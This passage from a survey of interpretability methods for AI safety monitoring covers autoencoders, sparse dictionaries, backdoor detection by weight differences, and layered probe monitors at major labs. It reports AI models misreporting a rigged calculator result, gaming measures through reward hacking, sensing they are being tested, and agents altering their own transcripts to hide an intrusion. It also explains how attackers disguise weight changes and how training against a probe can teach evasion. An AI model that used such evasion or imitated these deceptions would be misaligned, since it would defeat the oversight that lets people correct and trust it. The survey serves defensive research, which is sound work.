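This counts against the claim that SAEs are especially good at discovery, because the task was to find something the investigator couldn't have named. The SAE did have an atom for chocolate in recipes, which helped the agent notice a habit but not the reason behind it. The SAE's training data contained little that would have given it an atom for the reason. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of habits that agents found, but it helped mainly by connecting a habit to its cause.

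The test covers only one deliberately trained model, and parts of the set-up made success more likely. The researchers read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier work had located the concept of reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but not reward models. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The researchers also changed the grading rules to give more credit for evidence from the model's internals, though this applied to SAEs too.

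Another complication is that the verbalizer starts as a copy of the audited model, so its weights contain that model's knowledge. When it mentions the Oxford study, the information may come from the activation or from the verbalizer's own weights. An auditor can use the clue either way, but the difference matters for a monitor, because an alarm should mean that the concept is active now.

### Invented details

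An NLA can make up whole sentences, which goes further than an SAE giving an atom a misleading name. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that wasn't in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked many claims in NLA descriptions and found that those about a text's general theme were right more often than those about names or quotations. Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Training longer didn't reduce the rate of false claims.

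The reconstructor offers a partial check, because deleting a claim that describes something in the activation should make the reconstruction worse. Deleting true claims worsened it more on average than deleting false ones, but the difference was too noisy to show whether an individual claim was true. All these checks concern claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original, unlike claims about what the model believes.

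The researchers therefore confirm important readings by other means. In one test, they rigged a calculator tool to return 492 when the correct answer was 491. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the misreported result, and earlier descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. A separate analysis used a dictionary of SAE atoms to test this hypothesis, and supported it by finding an atom for "ends with 91" that was active while the model read the problem.

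For evaluation awareness, they checked whether readings changed in the expected direction. They sampled 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if the description for any of them referred to a test. The method flagged more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it suspected a test. In ordinary coding sessions, it flagged 2 of 50 transcripts, both conversations about designing evaluations. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the share of flagged transcripts or left it unchanged.

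Flagging a transcript when any one of 50 descriptions qualifies makes the count sensitive to rare errors. If each description had an independent 0.1% chance of error, about 5% of transcripts would be flagged by accident. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat the measure as a way to compare conditions, not as the model's actual degree of belief.

NLAs also use too much compute to serve as an alarm on all traffic. Describing one activation takes about 500 tokens, so describing every token of a 1,000-token reply would take half a million. Training takes a lot of compute too. The reinforcement learning for Gemma-3-27B took 1.5 days on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours.

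### Concepts trained to predict behaviour

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, train an encoder that turns each activation of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct into 16 active concepts out of 32,768. This is a learned dictionary with a TopK rule, much like an SAE's. But the encoder is trained to help a second language model, the decoder, predict the text that comes next, whereas an SAE is trained to rebuild the activation. Further training teaches the decoder to answer questions about the Llama model, such as what it has inferred about the user.

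The encoder never receives the question, so it can't prepare an answer and has to select concepts that are useful in general. An investigator can also check which concepts were available to the decoder. In one case, the model refused a harmful request and gave the user's safety as its reason, but the decoder answered that the reason was legal liability. Concepts described as related to liability were active. This makes liability a good hypothesis, but those concepts may not have influenced the refusal.

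The descriptions aren't always this helpful. In one example, the decoder had to determine whether the model assumed the user was male. The relevant concepts had descriptions about the names "Jeff" and "Luis". The decoder can apparently use these as signs of a male user, but a person reading the list might not, so the decoder may get the answer right for reasons the descriptions don't make clear.

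Huang and colleagues left the user's gender and age out of the question training. In tests on these attributes, the full method did about as well as a decoder that read the whole activation, but it did poorly when they replaced its encoder with an SAE's. Training an encoder to predict behaviour therefore seems to produce more useful concepts for this purpose than training it to rebuild activations. However, the SAE's concepts got better interpretability scores when it could use 50 active atoms and had enough training data. Restricting the decoder to a short list of concepts also reduced its performance on some harder tasks.

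### Comparing a model with its earlier version

A team with two versions of a model can narrow the search by looking for what changed, without having to name the change in advance. *Position* describes studies that did this by running an SAE on the outputs of two models and selecting the atoms that differed. One found that OLMo2-13B was better than OLMo2-7B at using archaic spellings in historical texts. A backdoor is harder to find this way, because the outputs may look the same until the secret trigger appears.

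*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) compares methods for finding backdoors without knowing the trigger. The researchers planted five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The hidden behaviours included giving a fixed reply, working a topic into normal answers and complying with harmful requests. In this setup, the investigator has both the suspect model and the public model it came from.

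Their best method subtracts the old weights from the new ones. Suppose fine-tuning has taught a layer to write one new direction u into the residual stream whenever its hidden units show a pattern v. The change in the layer's output matrix is then

ΔW = u vᵀ

The singular value decomposition, a standard calculation, recovers u from ΔW without any text. Real changes are messier, so the method takes the few strongest directions at each layer. The J++ lens then turns each direction into a ranked list of tokens. If the backdoor makes the model talk about whales, "whale" should be near the top.

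The researchers tested 12 settings, half of which used backdoors trained to leave no trace on ordinary text. In 11 of the 12, the weight method's top ten tokens included a word that named the behaviour. But each method had a weakness that an attacker could exploit.

| What the method compares | Backdoor leaves no trace on ordinary text | Attacker disguises the weight changes |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Mostly unaffected | Fails |
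| Activations on ordinary text | Fails | Still works |
| Output probabilities on ordinary text | Fails | Still works |

One disguise changes the order of a layer's hidden units. The model still computes the same outputs, but subtracting the old weights now compares unrelated units, so the result is mostly noise. Another disguise trains only the matrices that read from the residual stream, so the output matrices don't change. No single method resisted both an attack on the weights and an attack on the traces in ordinary text.

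The success rate also measures an easier task than discovery, because the researchers knew which word they were looking for. A real auditor would have to recognise "whale" as suspicious among lists from many layers. Control models show how easily an auditor could be misled. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained these models on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers. A method for finding the trigger often ranked it first or second in the backdoored model, but just as high in the control. The method had found what the model learned to detect during fine-tuning, which needn't switch on any hidden behaviour.

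Such comparisons can also use single neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE atoms. Neurons are also easier to match before and after fine-tuning, because neuron 512 normally remains neuron 512, whereas two separately trained SAEs would have different atoms.

Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original model to find those responsible for a trained behaviour. They studied backdoors; emergent misalignment, in which narrow training on bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely; and subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from data that seem unrelated to it. The comparisons helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also found that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons already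 had, so the original model's neurons are a natural place to start. An attacker could probably defeat a direct comparison by reordering the neurons, unless the auditor first matched them to the original neurons.

### What a discovery costs

Comparing models can sometimes produce an alarm directly. The earlier method *Watch the Weights*, as Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, flags prompts whose activations point unusually strongly along the directions that fine-tuning changed most. It stopped up to 100% of requests containing a trigger, with less than 1% false positives, and nobody had to name the directions first. With a learned dictionary, someone usually has to rank the atoms, work out what the best candidates mean, and check that they are related to the behaviour before they can build an alarm.

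Ranking causes a statistical problem because there are so many atoms. Suppose a team compares transcripts that users complained about with ordinary ones, and tests each of 100,000 atoms for a difference. If an unrelated atom has a 0.1% chance of passing the test, the expected number of spurious hits is

100,000 × 0.001 = 100

If 20 atoms are really related to the complaints and all of them pass, the team has 120 candidates, 83% of them spurious. Each will have a label, and it's easy to invent a story connecting a label to a complaint.

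The Bonferroni correction, the simplest one, divides the acceptable risk by the number of tests. To keep the chance of any spurious hit to at most 5% across 100,000 atoms, each atom must pass at 0.05 / 100,000, or one in two million. An atom active in 5% of the complaints and 1% of the ordinary transcripts needs about 390 transcripts of each kind for an even chance of passing the 0.1% test, and about 920 of each for the same chance after the correction. There may not be that many examples of a rare failure.

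A team that can tolerate a few false leads can limit the expected share of hits that are spurious, instead of the chance of having any. With a limit of 10%, the threshold in this example would be about one in 45,000. If the 20 real atoms all passed, only about two spurious ones would pass with them. Alternatively, the team can retest the 100 spurious and 20 real candidates on new transcripts at the 0.1% level, where on average only about 0.1 spurious candidates should pass.

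These corrections don't remove differences that are real but misleading. If the complaints come from longer conversations, an atom for long conversations will pass every test, even on new data. The team has to match the two sets for length, much as Petrowitsch and colleagues matched the prompts in their controls.

The remaining candidates still have to be named, but AI agents can now do much of this work. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), agents experimented on the neurons of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and described each one. Given a description, another model could tell passages that activated the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. In a stricter test of whether they understood a neuron, the agents could also write text that activated it more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

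The next step is to change the concept in the activations and see whether the behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for a prompt that asked for an odd number but stated that even numbers would earn a reward. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number. They edited the NLA's description so that even numbers brought a penalty, converted the edit into a direction, and added it at one token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than before, and more often than when they added a random direction. Such tests can fail even when the hypothesis is right. In the rabbit poem, changing the planned rhyme to "mouse" worked only about half the time, perhaps because the plan was spread over several tokens or layers.

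After confirming a concept and naming it well, the team still has to build a detector for the new behaviour. If the behaviour occurs in one conversation in 1,000, a description that is right 95% of the time would raise about 53 false alarms for every real one. The detector needs a much lower false positive rate, so the team has to collect examples of the behaviour and harmless conversations that resemble it.

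## Using both kinds in one monitor

Human-chosen and learned dictionaries miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. The most thorough way is to build both into the language model during training. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company Guide Labs did this with Steerling-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. For a team monitoring an existing model, it is simpler to use labelled concepts to check a learned dictionary, or to use a learned dictionary to find a concept and then train a linear probe to detect it.

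### A model with labelled and unlabelled concepts

Steerling-8B's training text contains more than a trillion tokens, too many for people to label. Guide Labs extracted hundreds of millions of short tags from sample documents, merged them into over 33,000 concepts, and had a language model name the concepts. A small model then marked which concepts occur in each chunk of text, usually 150 to 256 tokens long.

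Guide Labs checked 100 of the concepts by showing people the words most strongly associated with each one. People judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and that they were incoherent in 17%. For 34 of the concepts, people also rated how well different names fitted the words. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Most names are therefore reasonable, but an operator should check a name before an alarm depends on it.

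A concept module sits between the model's last layer and the matrix that produces token scores. It splits the last activation h into three parts:

h = labelled part + unlabelled part + remainder

A small network gives each labelled concept a probability, and the labelled part is the sum of the concepts' directions, weighted by these probabilities. A second network does the same for about 100,000 unlabelled concepts. It learns to reconstruct what the correct labelled concepts don't account for, and a penalty discourages it from duplicating them. In the version used for benchmarks, at most 32 labelled and 128 unlabelled concepts contribute at each token.

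To raise an alarm, a monitor would combine a named concept's probabilities over a chunk and compare the result with a threshold. In training, the module combines them as

p(chunk) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_T)

because the labels show only that a concept occurs somewhere in the chunk. One token with a probability of 0.78 gives a chunk probability of 0.78 if the others are at zero, but so do 150 tokens with a probability of 0.01 each. A monitor should therefore also look at the highest single value. An alarm on an unlabelled concept works in the same way once someone has found out what the concept means. The remainder can trigger an alarm when it is unusually large, with the weaknesses that all such alarms have.

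### What each part carries, and what it costs

The output matrix is linear, so each token's score is the exact sum of a labelled, an unlabelled and a remainder contribution. An SAE at the last layer would give an equally exact sum, because the remainder is by definition whatever the concepts leave over. Training matters more than this exactness, because it randomly drops out some of the remainder, which makes the model less likely to rely on it.

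On average, the labelled and unlabelled concepts together account for 87.6% of a prediction, and the remainder accounts for 12.4%. The first figure combines both kinds of concept, so it doesn't measure how much of a prediction comes from labelled ones. It also counts contributions by absolute size, even when they cancel. If the labelled concepts contribute 4 to a token's score, the unlabelled ones −3 and the remainder 1, the concepts' share is 7/8, or 87.5%, but the remainder supplies half of the total score of 2.

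Guide Labs could have raised the concepts' share to 100% by removing the remainder. It kept the remainder because the model was noticeably less capable without it.

Steerling-8B averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, while six open models of similar size averaged 57.8%. The other models used 2 to 16 times as much computing power, and their averages ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. They also had different training data, so the gap doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance.

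Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concept module, and concluded that the module makes text prediction only slightly worse and that this gap doesn't grow with scale. They acknowledge a flaw in this comparison. The list of concepts is the same size in every model, so the module takes up 89% of the parameters in a 10-million-parameter model but only 4% in Steerling-8B. This puts the smallest models at a disadvantage, which makes the benefit of scale look larger. Their fitted curves even imply that, with unlimited computing power, models with the module would predict text better than models without it, but this is probably an artefact.

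None of the four interpretability metrics measures how well the module detects a harm. Its average loss for detecting named concepts is 0.002, but nearly all of the 33,000 concepts are absent from any one chunk. If ten concepts applied to each chunk and all were equally common, a detector that ignored the text and always guessed the average frequency would have a loss of about 0.003. The module's low loss is therefore very weak evidence that it can detect rare dangers.

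The module also reads only the last activation, just before the model produces a token. The Jacobian lens found unspoken content such as "orange" in a range of layers, and some of it may have faded by that last activation. A monitor for hidden reasoning would probably need to read earlier layers too.

### Checking learned atoms against labelled ones

A team with an ordinary SAE can use labelled concepts as a test of its quality. Rocchi and colleagues do this with concept cones, where a dictionary's cone is the set of all vectors it can produce with non-negative weights. For a labelled direction v, the test looks for weights such that

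α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + … + αₙaₙ ≈ v, with every αᵢ ≥ 0

If a few atoms are enough for a close match, the SAE has recovered the concept. The number of atoms matters because a large dictionary's cone can contain almost every vector in the space, including meaningless directions.

A close match can still be misleading. In the earlier example, the best non-negative mix of software and pranks has a cosine of 0.88 with sabotage, although no atom represents sabotage. Absorption can cause the opposite error by keeping an atom inactive on some texts even if its direction is perfect. Rocchi and colleagues therefore compare activations as well as directions, and show that none of their measures is sufficient alone.

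The experiments used image models. How well an SAE matched the labelled concepts depended on its sparsity and dictionary size, and the match was best at a certain level of sparsity. Developers can use this match to choose between SAEs that rebuild activations equally well. They need it less for language models, where people can often interpret an atom from the words that activate it.

A safety team could use its labelled harm directions as an acceptance test for an SAE. Suppose the team has directions for 483 harms and the SAE recovers 400 of them. The monitor can use the matching atoms as alarms for those 400 harms, and the team can train probes for the other 83 and search the rest of the dictionary for harms it didn't list. But the 400 matches don't show that the SAE would recover a similar share of unlisted harms, which may be much rarer. A match can also fail because the labelled direction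 follows a topic instead of the harm.

Some hybrids use no labelled examples and take only names from people. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli and colleagues, 2026) describes one called DN-CBM, which trains an SAE on CLIP's image vectors and gives each atom the closest label from a fixed vocabulary. This takes little work, but every atom gets a label even when none in the vocabulary fits.

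### From a discovery to a probe

The third combination uses the learned dictionary for discovery and a probe for monitoring:

1. Run the dictionary on transcripts with a suspicious outcome, and look for atoms that distinguish them from matched ordinary transcripts.
2. Form a hypothesis about what the best candidates mean, and test it by changing the concept in the activations.
3. Collect examples of the behaviour, along with harmless texts that resemble it, and have people label them.
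4. Train a linear probe on the raw activations.
5. Set the threshold on ordinary traffic that the probe hasn't seen, then measure recall on new kinds of examples.

The probe replaces the atom because it usually detects a known concept better and takes much less compute.

Someone has to label the examples by reading them, because a probe trained on labels taken from the atom's activity would learn to miss the same cases the atom misses. The deception atom discussed earlier, for example, was inactive on concealed insider trades. If the team labels every text that activates this atom as deceptive and every other text as honest, the concealed trades are labeled honest. With deception along direction d and insider trading along direction t, the probe then has to give d a high score and d + t a low one. A direction such as d − t does this, and d − t is the same encoder row that caused the atom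 to miss these trades.

A natural language autoencoder can supply the hypothesis in place of an SAE. According to a mid-2026 issue of the newsletter *AI safety at the frontier*, these autoencoders are ready for audits before a model's release if auditors independently confirm their suggestions. Training a probe would also avoid the computation needed to describe every activation.

The closest published example of the whole procedure may be Goodfire's detector for reward hacking, although the company knew which concept it wanted from the start. Goodfire computed a direction as a difference of means from simple synthetic code examples. It then searched internet text for the passages that activated the direction most strongly, which is the usual method for naming learned atoms. One passage described manufacturers designing computers to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an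 AI system that hid information in an image to cheat at its task. Neither passage is code, which suggests that the direction represents gaming a measure rather than a quirk of the training examples.

Goodfire reports that its probes generalise well beyond their training data and catch cases that language models miss when reading the written reasoning. It also found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs across three open models and three benchmarks. If half of runs involve reward hacking, 99% of the alarms from a detector with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate are correct. Harm is much rarer in ordinary traffic, so most of the same detector's alarms would be false there.

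### A two-stage monitor

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, and 100 of them are harmful. The first stage is a probe with 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate. The second stage has 95% recall and the same false positive rate, but takes too much compute to run on every exchange. The table assumes that the two stages make their errors independently.

| Monitor | Harmful exchanges flagged | Harmless exchanges flagged | Share of alarms that are real |
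|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Second stage alone | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| Both in sequence | about 86 | about 100 | 46% |

The second stage examines only the 10,089 exchanges that the first flagged, about 1% of the traffic. Nearly half of the final alarms are real, compared with fewer than one in 100 for either stage alone.

The second stage can't recover the ten harmful exchanges that the first stage missed, so the first stage's threshold should be low. If a lower threshold gave the first stage 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the pair would catch about 93 harmful exchanges and raise about 500 false alarms. The second stage would have to examine 5% of the traffic.

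An alarm for unfamiliar content has to run alongside the probes rather than after them, because the first stage would filter out harms it has no probe for. Its false alarms therefore add to theirs. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, it would flag nearly 10,000 more harmless exchanges. That is acceptable if an AI investigator reviews them, but not if the service blocks the users.

The team could instead run the learned dictionary on a random sample. If an unlisted behaviour occurs in 100 exchanges out of a million, a 1% sample contains one case on average and has a 63% chance of containing at least one. Discovering the behaviour this way is slow because the statistical tests need far more than one example.

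### When both stages make the same mistake

If the two stages are not independent, the number of harmful exchanges caught barely changes, because with recalls of 90% and 95% the pair must catch between 85 and 90 of the 100. The number of false alarms can vary much more. Each stage flags 9,999 harmless exchanges when it runs on all the traffic, so the pair could raise anywhere from no false alarms, if the stages never flag the same harmless exchange, to 9,999, if they always flag the same ones.

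Suppose two probes are applied to the same activation, and harmless activations vary like random noise of equal strength in every direction. The correlation between the probes' scores then equals the cosine of the angle between their directions.

| Cosine between the probes | False alarms from both in sequence | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 46% |
| 0.5 | about 1,300 | 6% |
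| 0.8 | about 3,700 | 2% |

A probe on raw activations and a detector based on SAE atoms would probably share some failures if both look for the same harm. The SAE computes its code from the activation, so the code can't contain information that the activation lacks. If the model doesn't represent a request as harmful, both will miss it. Fine-tuning the model changes the activations that both rely on, and if they were trained on the same labelled texts, they may have learned the same shortcut. An attacker's prompt that hides the harm from one may also hide it from the other.

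A language model that reads the text has different weaknesses from a probe, which is a good argument for the common arrangement of running a probe first and a language model second. But both stages respond to the same prompt, so a story that makes a request look like fiction could mislead both.

A team can measure the overlap directly. If two detectors each flag 1% of harmless exchanges and their errors are independent, about 10 out of 100,000 harmless exchanges should trigger both. If 300 do, the second stage is removing far fewer false alarms than its 1% false positive rate suggests.

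### Upkeep and inspection

A change to the model affects each part of a combined monitor differently:

| Part | What the team can keep | After fine-tuning | After switching to a new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Texts and labels | Reset the threshold, and retrain if recall has fallen | Retrain |
| Token directions | Word lists | Recompute | Recompute, and adapt the lists to the new vocabulary |
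| SAE | Training texts | Test on new activations, and train further if needed | Retrain, and name every atom again |
| Built-in concept module | Labelled texts | Include labels in the fine-tuning data | Build it into the new model's training |
| Written rules | The rules | Retest | Retest |

Teams can easily overlook thresholds, because a probe can still rank examples well after a model update even if its false positive rate has multiplied. Otherwise, probes need the least work, as long as the team has kept its examples. Replacing an SAE takes more work, because the team has to rebuild every alarm that used one of the old atoms. Guide Labs had to label concepts in the whole dataset it used to train Steerling-8B to follow instructions.

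A monitor can avoid most of this work by reading the activations of a separate model that never changes, as Rakuten's detector for personal data does. This approach suits checking what users write, but it can't show what is happening inside the main model.

Fine-tuning can also make a detector look unnecessary when it isn't. Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but Shone and Dunlap found that most of the methods they tested on cybersecurity knowledge appear to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A team may therefore still need its probe for a danger after the model has stopped answering questions about it.

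The parts also differ in who can check them. A lawyer or policy specialist can read a rule like GAVEL's and object to it. An outsider can examine the texts and labels used to train a probe, its error rates, and the passages that activate it most, but nobody can judge it from its thousands of weights. An SAE atom comes with a readable name, though the name may be wrong. In all three cases, checking that the detector works as described requires access to the model's activations, which developers of closed models rarely give outsiders. Publishing the rules would help critics, but also help attackers evade the monitor.

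### What the laboratories use

The January issue of *AI safety at the frontier* (2026) compares the two-stage monitors of Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Google DeepMind's probes read one middle layer and check only the user's messages, for requests for help with cyberattacks. Anthropic's probes read every layer and also check the model's replies, for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's system did well when testers tried to break it. Known jailbreaks still succeeded more than 1% of the time against every method Google DeepMind tested, although cyberattacks are the harder problem, according to the newsletter.

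Both monitors look for misuse by people, whereas OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for catching misbehaviour by the company's own models in internal use. Activation probes form the first layer. A model then reviews the case, followed by an investigative agent, a further automated investigation and a human response. OpenAI wants staff to be able to step in before an incident escalates, and it tests the system on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

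These first layers all use probes for concepts that people chose, partly because probes take much less compute than a second language model and partly because text can be unreliable evidence. According to Goodfire, OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 tried to alter their own transcripts to hide what they had done.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team also prefers simple methods on principle. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Neel Nanda and colleagues explain that the team has given up trying to fully reverse-engineer models so it can work directly on safety problems. They recommend starting with methods such as prompting and probing, and adding complexity only when those fail.

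Lindsey writes that Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change, from focusing on a complete understanding of neural networks to prioritizing work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is the fear that reading a model's output and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. OpenAI has reported that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey argues that this makes it more urgent to improve and deploy monitors that read activations.

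Another reason is a growing need to investigate incidents in which models have attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was thinking when it acted but can't always say in advance which concept to look for, so learned methods are more useful here than in a first-stage alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, for example, used natural language autoencoders in the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release.

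A monitor may also stop working if developers train the model against it. If a model loses reward whenever a probe raises an alarm, it may learn to misbehave in ways the probe doesn't detect. *AI safety at the frontier* notes that neither Google DeepMind's nor Anthropic's system addresses this, while OpenAI treats avoiding such incentives as part of its monitoring work. A developer could keep some detectors, perhaps including a learned dictionary, out of training and use them only for checks. These checks would be weak if the model had learned to hide the concept from every method that reads its activations.
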